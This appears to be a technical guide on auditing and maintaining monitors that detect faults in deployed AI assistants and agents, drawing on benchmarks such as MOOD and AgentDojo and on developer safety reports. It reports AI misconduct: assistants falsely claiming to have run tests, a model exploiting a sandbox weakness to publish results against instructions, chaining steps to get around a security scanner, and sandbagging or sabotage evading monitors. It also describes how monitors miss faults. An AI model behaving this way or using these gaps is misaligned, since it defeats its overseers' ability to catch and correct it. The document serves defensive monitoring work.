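*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which this EU law requires online platforms to report, should mean precision and recall. Its example is a keyword filter for toxic comments that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A language model sorted the comments that the filter did not flag into bands, and a small pilot sample from each band showed where further labels would help most. In a simulation, this method reduced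 the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor model makes the audit less efficient but does not bias it, because people make the final judgement.

About 4% of the remaining comments were toxic, so even a small pilot would find some. In the running example, though, a pilot of a few hundred sessions per band would probably find no faults. Wei and colleagues also found that adding more bands stopped helping when toxic comments were rarer.

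If the operator skipped the low band, the audit would put recall at about 41% no matter how many sessions reviewers checked, because it would miss the 33 faults there. So every session needs some chance of review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest ensures this in a daily audit of what its users see. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant added to the score keeps that chance above zero. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection.

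Each of these estimates needs an interval that works even when reviewers find no faults in some bands. Webber recommends treating the fault rate in each band as uncertain, with a weak starting assumption equivalent to half a fault and half a healthy session. The analyst then simulates many plausible rates and calculates recall for each. For the audit that found 28, 4 and 0 faults, this gives a 95% interval from about 9% to 60%. The more common normal approximation can give impossible limits. For one team in a 2009 evaluation of legal searches, it put the upper limit on recall at 107%, while Webber's method gave an interval from 45% to 93%.

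### Planting faults

Testers can avoid the shortage of faults by making their own. Suppose they set up 200 sessions in which the assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran, and the detector flags 55 of them. Recall on these seeded faults is 28%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 34%. Finding 200 natural faults by reviewing sessions at random would take about two million reviews.

That interval is narrow because it covers only chance variation among faults planted in the same way. Natural faults may differ. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults planted in the cloud software OpenStack, notes that a planted bug can be useful for testing without being representative of the bugs left in finished software. Whether it is representative depends on the kind of change, its location, what activates it, the context and how the software fails. For a deceptive assistant, the testers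 would compare the type of lie, when it occurs in the session, what prompts it, the user's task and what the user sees.

Deception is especially hard to plant convincingly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. An assistant instructed to deceive may only be playing a role. One trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A detector that catches these cases might still miss an assistant that plans its deception.

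Three checks can reveal a poor imitation:

- **Plant everything except the fault.** If the testers used a special instruction to produce the lie, they can run other sessions with an equally unusual but harmless instruction. If many more than 1% of these raise an alarm, the detector is partly responding to the instruction.
- **Try to tell planted faults from natural ones.** A classifier that can do this easily has found a difference. The comparison should use only faults that raised an alarm, since nearly all the known natural ones did. With 55 planted and 28 natural faults, a score with no real information would usually have an AUC between 0.37 and 0.63 on cases it was not trained on, so the test can detect only large differences.
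- **Plant the same fault in several ways.** If recall is 60% with one method and 20% with another, neither figure is a safe estimate for natural faults.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the method used to plant a fault matters. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault. In one test of realism, a language model tries to distinguish the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. Accuracy near 50% means that training left no obvious trace in that reasoning. A second test checks whether the organism's activations on ordinary web text reveal what the researchers trained it to do.

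The researchers retrained 80 small organisms, each with a hidden decision rule, using a method that disturbed their other abilities less. In the organisms whose general knowledge and conversation improved most, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, also became better at revealing the rule. In a second collection of 19 organisms, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that planting a fault clumsily can make a detector look worse than it is, as well as better. Both realism tests compare the organism with the original model on ordinary inputs, so they can expose side effects of training but cannot show that the planted fault resembles a natural one.

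Seeded faults also cover only the types that testers think of, which is one reason the MOOD benchmark tests detectors on types of failure left out of training.

### When reviewers make mistakes

An audit relies on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. When faults are rare, even very accurate reviewers can ruin the estimate by occasionally calling a healthy session faulty. The table shows the recall that a large audit of the running example would give if reviewers recognised every real fault.

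| Healthy sessions that reviewers call faulty | Reported recall |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |

If reviewers wrongly report a fault in 1 of every 1,000 fault-free sessions, they would report about 10 false faults in 10,000 low-band sessions and find 0.4 real ones on average. Pinterest uses language models to label the samples, and Dobi and colleagues word the models' instructions mainly to limit such false positives.

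If reviewers recognise 80% of faults in every band, the estimated number of faults is too low, but recall does not change, because reviewers undercount caught and missed faults in the same proportion. Silent faults, which raised no alarm, are probably harder to recognise, though, since they show fewer of the usual signs. If reviewers recognise 80% of the faults that raised an alarm and 40% of the silent ones, the reported recall rises from 28% to 43%.

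The Rogan-Gladen correction, from 1978, adjusts for known reviewer errors. If reviewers recognise a share *r* of faulty sessions and wrongly flag a share *f* of healthy ones, then

true share of faults = (reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the low band, with *r* = 80% and *f* = 0.1%, reviewers would report faults in 0.103% of sessions. Almost all of those reports would be wrong, so the correction subtracts *f* from a nearly equal number. If the operator believed *f* was 0.11%, the corrected share would be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for corrected estimates when *r* and *f* come from a limited set of cases with known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when *r* is barely larger than *f*.

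*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, avoids the problem by correcting only within reports that a text search had already selected, 78% of which were true cases. The low band has no group with such a high share of true cases, so a better remedy is to recheck every session that a reviewer calls faulty, using stronger evidence such as rerunning the assistant's tests. With *f* = 0.1%, the audit of 30,000 sessions would leave only about 60 to recheck, half of them real faults. Rechecking would not find faults that the first reviewer missed.

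For some faults, more evidence may not show whether the fault is present. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. A reviewer could read every summary and still not know whether the model was planning to conceal its bias or had only learned a habit. An operator can make the verdicts more reliable by defining the fault as something reviewers can check against a log, such as claiming to have run tests that never ran. The audit then measures recall for false claims, whatever the reason for them.

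### What a recall claim should include

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report in *Catching One in Five* the recall of an automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in the agent's test conversations. The check had caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In another batch, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so its recall there could be anywhere from 0% to 14%. Because the check raised no alarms in that batch, the Rogan-Gladen correction could not estimate the true number of defects from its output.

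The paper also shows why the claim must define what counts as an alarm. The language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check passed all 220 because its pass-or-fail rule depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. Counting the notes as alarms would have given a very different recall.

For the three-indicator detector, a careful claim would read: "At a 1% false alarm rate, we estimate that the detector catches 44% of sessions in which the assistant falsely claims to have run tests (95% interval 9% to 60%). We reviewed all of one day's alarms and confirmed 28 faults. We also confirmed 4 faults in a random sample of 10,000 sessions from the band just below the threshold, and none in a random sample of 10,000 from the remaining sessions. Separately, the detector caught 55 of 200 faults that we planted by instructing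 the assistant to lie."

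## Monitoring deployed AI systems

An audit of sessions the detector did not flag measures its recall on past traffic. The detector can get worse after deployment, even if nobody changes it, as users bring new requests, engineers connect new tools and the developer replaces the model. The indicators it combines partly determine how much worse it gets.

### Indicators available on a running model

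A running language model or agent leaves several kinds of evidence, and each has a different blind spot.

| Indicator | What it reads | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Guard-model score | The text of the conversation | Kinds of failure missing from its training data |
| Perplexity | How improbable the text is, averaged over all its tokens | A short lie in an otherwise ordinary conversation |
| Activation distance | How far a model's internal activations are from those on known safe conversations | Failures that produce familiar activations |
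| Probe | Patterns in the activations that it learned from labelled examples | Distinctions that its examples did not teach |
| Action record | Which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs | Lies to the user that involve no unusual action |
| Written reasoning | The notes a model writes before it answers or acts | Plans that the model does not write down |

Perplexity and activation distance are both out-of-distribution detectors, meaning that they score how unlike its reference data a case is without judging whether it is harmful. For a text of *n* tokens to which a language model gives the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>,

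perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*)

Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, of which 485 are ordinary, with a perplexity of 4, and 15 form a lie, with a perplexity of 40. The perplexity of the whole conversation is only 4.3. If the conversation instead had 300 tokens of mildly odd flattery, with a perplexity of 8, and 200 ordinary tokens, its perplexity would be 6.1. Averaging therefore makes faults easier to detect when they spread over many words.

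Activation distance is the score **x**ᵀ **S**⁻¹ **x** from the discussion of unlabelled faults, applied to thousands of activations instead of a few readings. The square root of this score is the Mahalanobis distance.

Probes are cheap, as Google's tests on Gemini showed, but a probe may learn the wrong distinction, as the one for leaked secrets did.

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of deception when it is honest, but it may be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence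 that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text.

### The MOOD benchmark

Testing a guard model on a new kind of failure is difficult, because commercial guards have already trained on most of the known kinds. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got around this by training their own guards on a restricted dataset. It contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it leaves out seven types of failure that the benchmark, called MOOD, then uses as tests:

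- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request and the assistant complies.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant uses a tool that does not exist, or reports success after a tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant does something the user did not ask for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger, and does not mention it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.
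- **Scheming:** the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans long-term harm.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

Feng and colleagues had a language model check the training data for these failures. It flagged about 3% of conversations for jailbreaks, 8% for controlling and less than 2% for the others. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

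They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. About 22 conversations therefore determine the threshold, and the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. To fuse a guard with an out-of-distribution detector, they used a weighted sum:

score = guard score + λ × out-of-distribution score

The weight on unfamiliarity, λ, cannot be tuned on the seven failure types because the detector is supposed never to have seen them. Feng and colleagues instead chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on *familiar* unsafe conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. When they used both out-of-distribution detectors, they first put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them.

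The table shows recall for detectors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. The second column shows recall for a detector that takes the highest score from five guards.

| Type of failure | One guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + activation distance | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
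| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of all eight** | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
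| **Average of the seven unseen types** | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall by about 7 percentage points. Adding four more guards lowered it slightly, because the five guards' outputs were highly correlated. An ensemble based on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, gained 1.5 points, so extra guards have little effect in either direction.

The averages include three types, out of seven, on which no method reached 20%: the two kinds of tool deception and insecure code. "Missing tools" is the type closest to the running example, in which an assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran. The best detector in the table caught 2.7% of those conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, not much better than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

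Perplexity fails here because only a few tokens in such a conversation are unusual. Activation distance helps a little more. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard and found that familiar conversations lie roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lie near this line, so they look familiar. The relative gain was largest for tool deception and insecure code, which lie further from the line, but recall started near zero. On the larger guard, recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

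The researchers also had language models trained only on general instructions rate each conversation for safety from 0 to 100. With false alarms limited to 1% of safe conversations, five of the six models tested caught no unsafe conversations, probably because of tied ratings. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst rating, any threshold that flags anything will exceed the limit. A score used to screen for rare faults therefore needs to distinguish finely between the most suspicious cases.

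### How much the added detectors are worth

Feng and colleagues emphasise that a small fused detector can match a much larger guard. With Qwen2.5, a 1.5B-parameter guard plus both detectors reached 36.7%, against 36.0% for a 32B guard alone. The result does not hold for the other model family, Gemma 2, where the 2B guard with both detectors reached 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9B guard alone.

The gain also nearly vanished on Gemma 2 27B, where adding both detectors raised the average from 40.4% to 40.8%. Recall barely changed on any failure type, which suggests that the rule for λ set a very small weight. Activation distance alone did better, at 43.0%. The rule sets the weight using only familiar faults, so the weight can be poor for unfamiliar ones.

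Loosening the threshold also raises recall. At a 2% false alarm rate, the 9B guard alone had an average recall of 44.1%, so adding both detectors helped about as much as doubling the guard's false alarms. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, the best combination beat the guard by only 2.3 points, and operators looking for rare faults usually need much stricter thresholds than that.

More varied training data helped more than the out-of-distribution detectors did. The researchers retrained the 9B guard seven times, each time adding six of the failure types and testing on the seventh. Average recall on the unseen type rose from 31% to 52%. Part of this gain came from similarity between the types, since training on one kind of tool deception helps the guard detect some cases of the other.

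To separate the two effects, they compared these guards with a union of six guards, each trained on one added type, which flagged a conversation if any of the six did. Joint training was clearly better for scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), but not for most other types. The comparison is somewhat unfair to joint training, because six guards with a false alarm rate of 1% each can have a combined rate of up to 6%. Detection of insecure code stayed at 2% even after training on the six other types, so varied data cannot replace searching for indicators that respond to that fault.

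### Harmless novelty

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often the added detectors flag unusual but harmless sessions. Without the added detectors, the guard flagged none of them.

| Detector | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + activation distance | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + activation distance, with 20 Swahili samples added to its reference data | 7.6% |

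In the running example, suppose 1% of healthy sessions were as unfamiliar as Swahili was. The best combination would flag almost 10,000 of them a day, which would double its false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, the operator could get almost the same recall by using only the guard and loosening its threshold to 2%. The added detectors are therefore worthwhile only if harmless unfamiliar sessions are rarer than this or the operator can train the detector to accept them.

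Twenty samples produced most of the reduction in false positives for Swahili, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can remove such false positives very easily. But the Swahili conversations formed one large group that the researchers already knew to be harmless, and the remaining false positive rate of 7.6% is far above the intended 1%.

Novelty in live traffic is more scattered. If 10,000 unusual sessions a day came from 1,000 small groups, verifying twenty samples from each group would take 20,000 reviews, or 40 days at 500 a day, and more groups would appear in the meantime. Samples from one group may reduce the number needed from related groups, but the Swahili test cannot show by how much.

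Accepting novelty also carries a risk. Once the detector treats Swahili as normal, it will probably be less likely to flag a deceptive session in Swahili, and Feng and colleagues did not test unsafe conversations in that language. A new fault also looks like harmless novelty until someone recognises it. If reviewers add its first twenty cases to the reference data by mistake, the detector will learn to ignore it. Adding harmless novelty to the reference data is practical for a few large groups that cause many alarms, provided reviewers check the samples carefully, but not for novelty that nobody has yet identified.

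### When an agent gets new tools

Healthy sessions also change when an agent gains new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured how this affects their detectors for hijacked agents. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data.

The regression that combined behavioural features with tool counts had a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, but that figure depends heavily on which benign sessions the test includes. It would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

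The researchers then hid the names of some tools at test time, so the detectors treated those tools as new. The table compares the two extremes. The sequence network is the neural network that reads tool calls in order.

| Detector | AUC, all tools familiar | AUC, no tools familiar | False alarms, all familiar | False alarms, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
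| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely. The combined regression scored 0.049 higher than its behavioural part when all tools were familiar and 0.043 lower when none were. The two were level when about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, so an operator can lose the benefit of fusion without replacing the whole toolset.

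The cause was a set of inputs that the detectors had never met in training. When no tool is familiar, every tool count is zero. In the regression, the tool counts then contribute the same constant to every session:

log odds = (weights × behavioural features) + constant

A constant cannot change the ranking, so the ranking depended only on the behavioural weights. The regression had fitted those weights together with the tool counts, and by themselves they rank sessions worse than weights fitted to behaviour only. The constant also multiplied every session's estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven, bringing each session closer to an alarm. The sequence network had a code for unknown tools, but it never learned what the code should mean because no training session contained an unknown tool.

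Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple remedy called dropout, which hides some inputs during training. For the regression, they added a copy of every training session with its tool counts set to zero. For the network, they replaced each tool with the code for an unknown tool 20% of the time. When all tools were familiar, the network's AUC was 0.943, no lower than without dropout. When none were familiar, dropout raised the AUC from 0.674 to 0.794, and the false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

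Dropout removed most of the harm but did not make the fusion useful on new tools. In a harder test, the researchers held out a whole field of work and all its tools. The combined regression with dropout then ranked sessions almost exactly as the behaviour-only detector did. The network with dropout had a lower AUC than the behaviour-only detector in all five fields.

Untrained inputs don't fully explain why the thresholds failed. Another detector converted each step into numbers that represent its meaning, so a new tool was not an untrained input. It still ranked sessions well in the held-out fields, with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.959, but it needed new thresholds. In three fields its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and in the other two its recall fell to 35% and 62%.

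The evidence for the reversal comes mostly from synthetic sessions, which are an extreme case because no two fields share a tool. In a similar test on recorded sessions of real agents, the combined regression did not consistently perform worse than its behavioural part alone.

### Detectors that learned their benchmark

The detectors did worse on entirely different data. Abbasi and colleagues took the detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. The test included 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 benign ones, and only 7.5% of the tool calls used a tool that AgentDrift also contains. None of the detectors beat chance, with AUCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The same kinds of detector reached AUCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other tasks within AgentDojo, so it was possible to tell the hijacked sessions from the benign ones.

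A simple word-frequency classifier had an AUC of 0.999 within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. In AgentDrift, its strongest indicator of a session without a successful attack was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and 5% of hijacked ones because of how the data had been generated. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no benign session. Such a detector learns patterns specific to its dataset, and a live service will have different ones. Features that the monitored party can write are also unreliable, because they can change without any change in the fault.

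AlignmentCheck, the published prompt that has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request, did transfer. Without training on either benchmark, it reached an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with an open Llama model as the judge. Its criterion may be closer to the real fault than word counts are. However, Meta developed the prompt and had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so the figure may be optimistic.

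The ranking was good, but most of the alarms were false. The released rule flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of benign ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. In the running example, it would catch 90 faults a day and raise about 173,000 false alarms.

A stronger judge helped on only one benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false alarm rate on AgentDojo fell to 3.8% and precision at a 2% attack rate rose to 32% (95% interval: 20% to 59%). On AgentDrift, the same model flagged 31% of the sessions that had not been hijacked, and precision was 5.4%. Operators cannot assume that either result will hold on their own traffic.

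### What developers report about their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their monitoring in 2026, but they gave few figures that would let an outsider calculate recall or precision.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and published them on GitHub. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a security scanner. OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory rather than judging each action alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

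OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Another reviewer might have called one of them serious, because it was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. The post gives no counts, false alarm rate or precision. The replay used the kinds of incident that had prompted the safeguards, so it resembles the "familiar unsafe" row in MOOD more than the unseen types.

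The September overview of GPT-6 Astra describes wider coverage. OpenAI monitors all external use in which the model calls tools, and internally it monitors full trajectories, including the written reasoning. The overview's only figure about alarms is a comparison from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

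Astra could have half as many flags because it has half as many faults. The monitor could also be catching a smaller share of its faults, which might happen if Astra writes less incriminating reasoning. If most of the flags were false, the difference might come more from healthy sessions than from faulty ones. Knowing the monitor's precision for each model would help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions, which supports the explanation that it has fewer faults.

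More is known about the coverage of Anthropic's monitoring. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, lists the share of internal traffic that each monitor reads:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning from common agent software | Reply only | All |
| Replies with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
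| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers. According to rud.is, the monitoring does not cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to disable it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that Anthropic has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

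Recall falls in proportion to the share of sessions the detector reads. If the three-indicator detector read a random quarter of sessions, it would catch 7 of the 100 daily faults instead of 28. Sampling individual calls reduces recall less when a fault involves several of them. A 25% sample has a 68% chance of including at least one of four faulty calls.

Every later stage can miss faults too. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the next filter kept 60% of those, reviewers would see only 54% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases,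 an example of the verification bias described earlier. It recommends that companies publish the share of traffic they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.

One published search used a very loose first stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic looked for models that had reached the open internet during exercises. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review. If 100 transcripts contained real incidents, about one in 92,000 flagged transcripts would be relevant. A list with so few relevant transcripts would be useless to human reviewers, but Anthropic used its own models for much of the closer review.

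### A maintenance routine

A broken detector raises no alarms, so its failure can be mistaken for an absence of faults. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off a classifier for biological weapons risks in a system where contractors chatted with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting stopped both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. The company later scanned the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that a manual check of the 62 that did not come from authorised testing found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

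Counting alarms could have exposed the problem early. If the classifier had normally flagged only a tenth as many conversations as the later scan did, it would have raised about ten alarms a month, and the chance of a month with none would have been about 1 in 20,000.

Some failures do not change the number of alarms. The table shows what would happen to the three-indicator detector in the running example if the operator did not adjust its threshold.

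| What changes | False alarms a day | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,999 | 28 |
| One indicator rises by half a standard deviation in all sessions | 20,800 | 38 |
| One indicator sticks at its healthy average | 2,200 | 8 |
| A software error attaches one indicator's readings to the wrong sessions | 9,999 | 12 |
| A new model's faults show up in only one of the three indicators | 9,999 | 4 |

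The operator should track the daily number of alarms and investigate falls as well as rises. If sessions were independent, the count would usually stay within 200 of its average. Related sessions make it vary more, so past weeks are a better guide to the normal range. The count is a poor measure of how common faults are, because if faults doubled to 200 a day, the detector would raise only 28 more alarms.

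Tracking each indicator's distribution shows where a change comes from. Useful figures include the average, the share of readings above the usual 99th percentile and the share of missing readings, calculated separately for each language and product feature. With a million sessions a day, even a trivial shift is statistically significant, so the operator should set limits on the size of a shift. For agents, the operator should also separately chart the share of tool calls that use tools missing from the training data. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, tool counts stopped helping when that share reached about half.

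When the distributions have shifted, the operator can recalibrate by setting a new threshold on recent sessions, which usually contain too few faults to affect it much. But reviewers should check a sample of the recent alarms first. Suppose a model update made 2% of sessions deceptive. The detector would raise about 15,300 alarms a day, and resetting the threshold to produce the usual 10,000 would hide much of the increase. About 36% of the alarms after the update would be real, so reviewing twenty of them would almost certainly reveal the cause.

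Recalibration restores the number of alarms but not the quality of the ranking. Abbasi and colleagues reset their thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field of work. The combined regression's false alarm rate fell from above 50% to between 22% and 31%, but the sequence network's recall dropped sharply to between 12% and 27%. If the ranking has got worse, the operator has to refit the weights or find better indicators.

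The problems in the last two rows of the table change neither the alarm rate nor any indicator's overall distribution, so only tests with known faults can reveal them. Testers can send a few planted faults through the whole system each day to check whether alarms still reach a reviewer. After every change of model or tools, they can use a larger batch to compare the fused detector with each of its components, with all thresholds set to the same false alarm rate on recent healthy sessions. They should plant these faults in the new model, because recordings of the old one may no longer be representative.

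The fused detector and its components should all score the same planted faults, so that the operator can compare any two detectors by counting the faults that only one of them catches. Suppose that among 200 planted faults, the fused detector catches 15 that its best component misses and misses 5 that the component catches. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the component does better instead, the operator should run it alone until a reweighted fused detector outperforms it on a new batch of planted faults.
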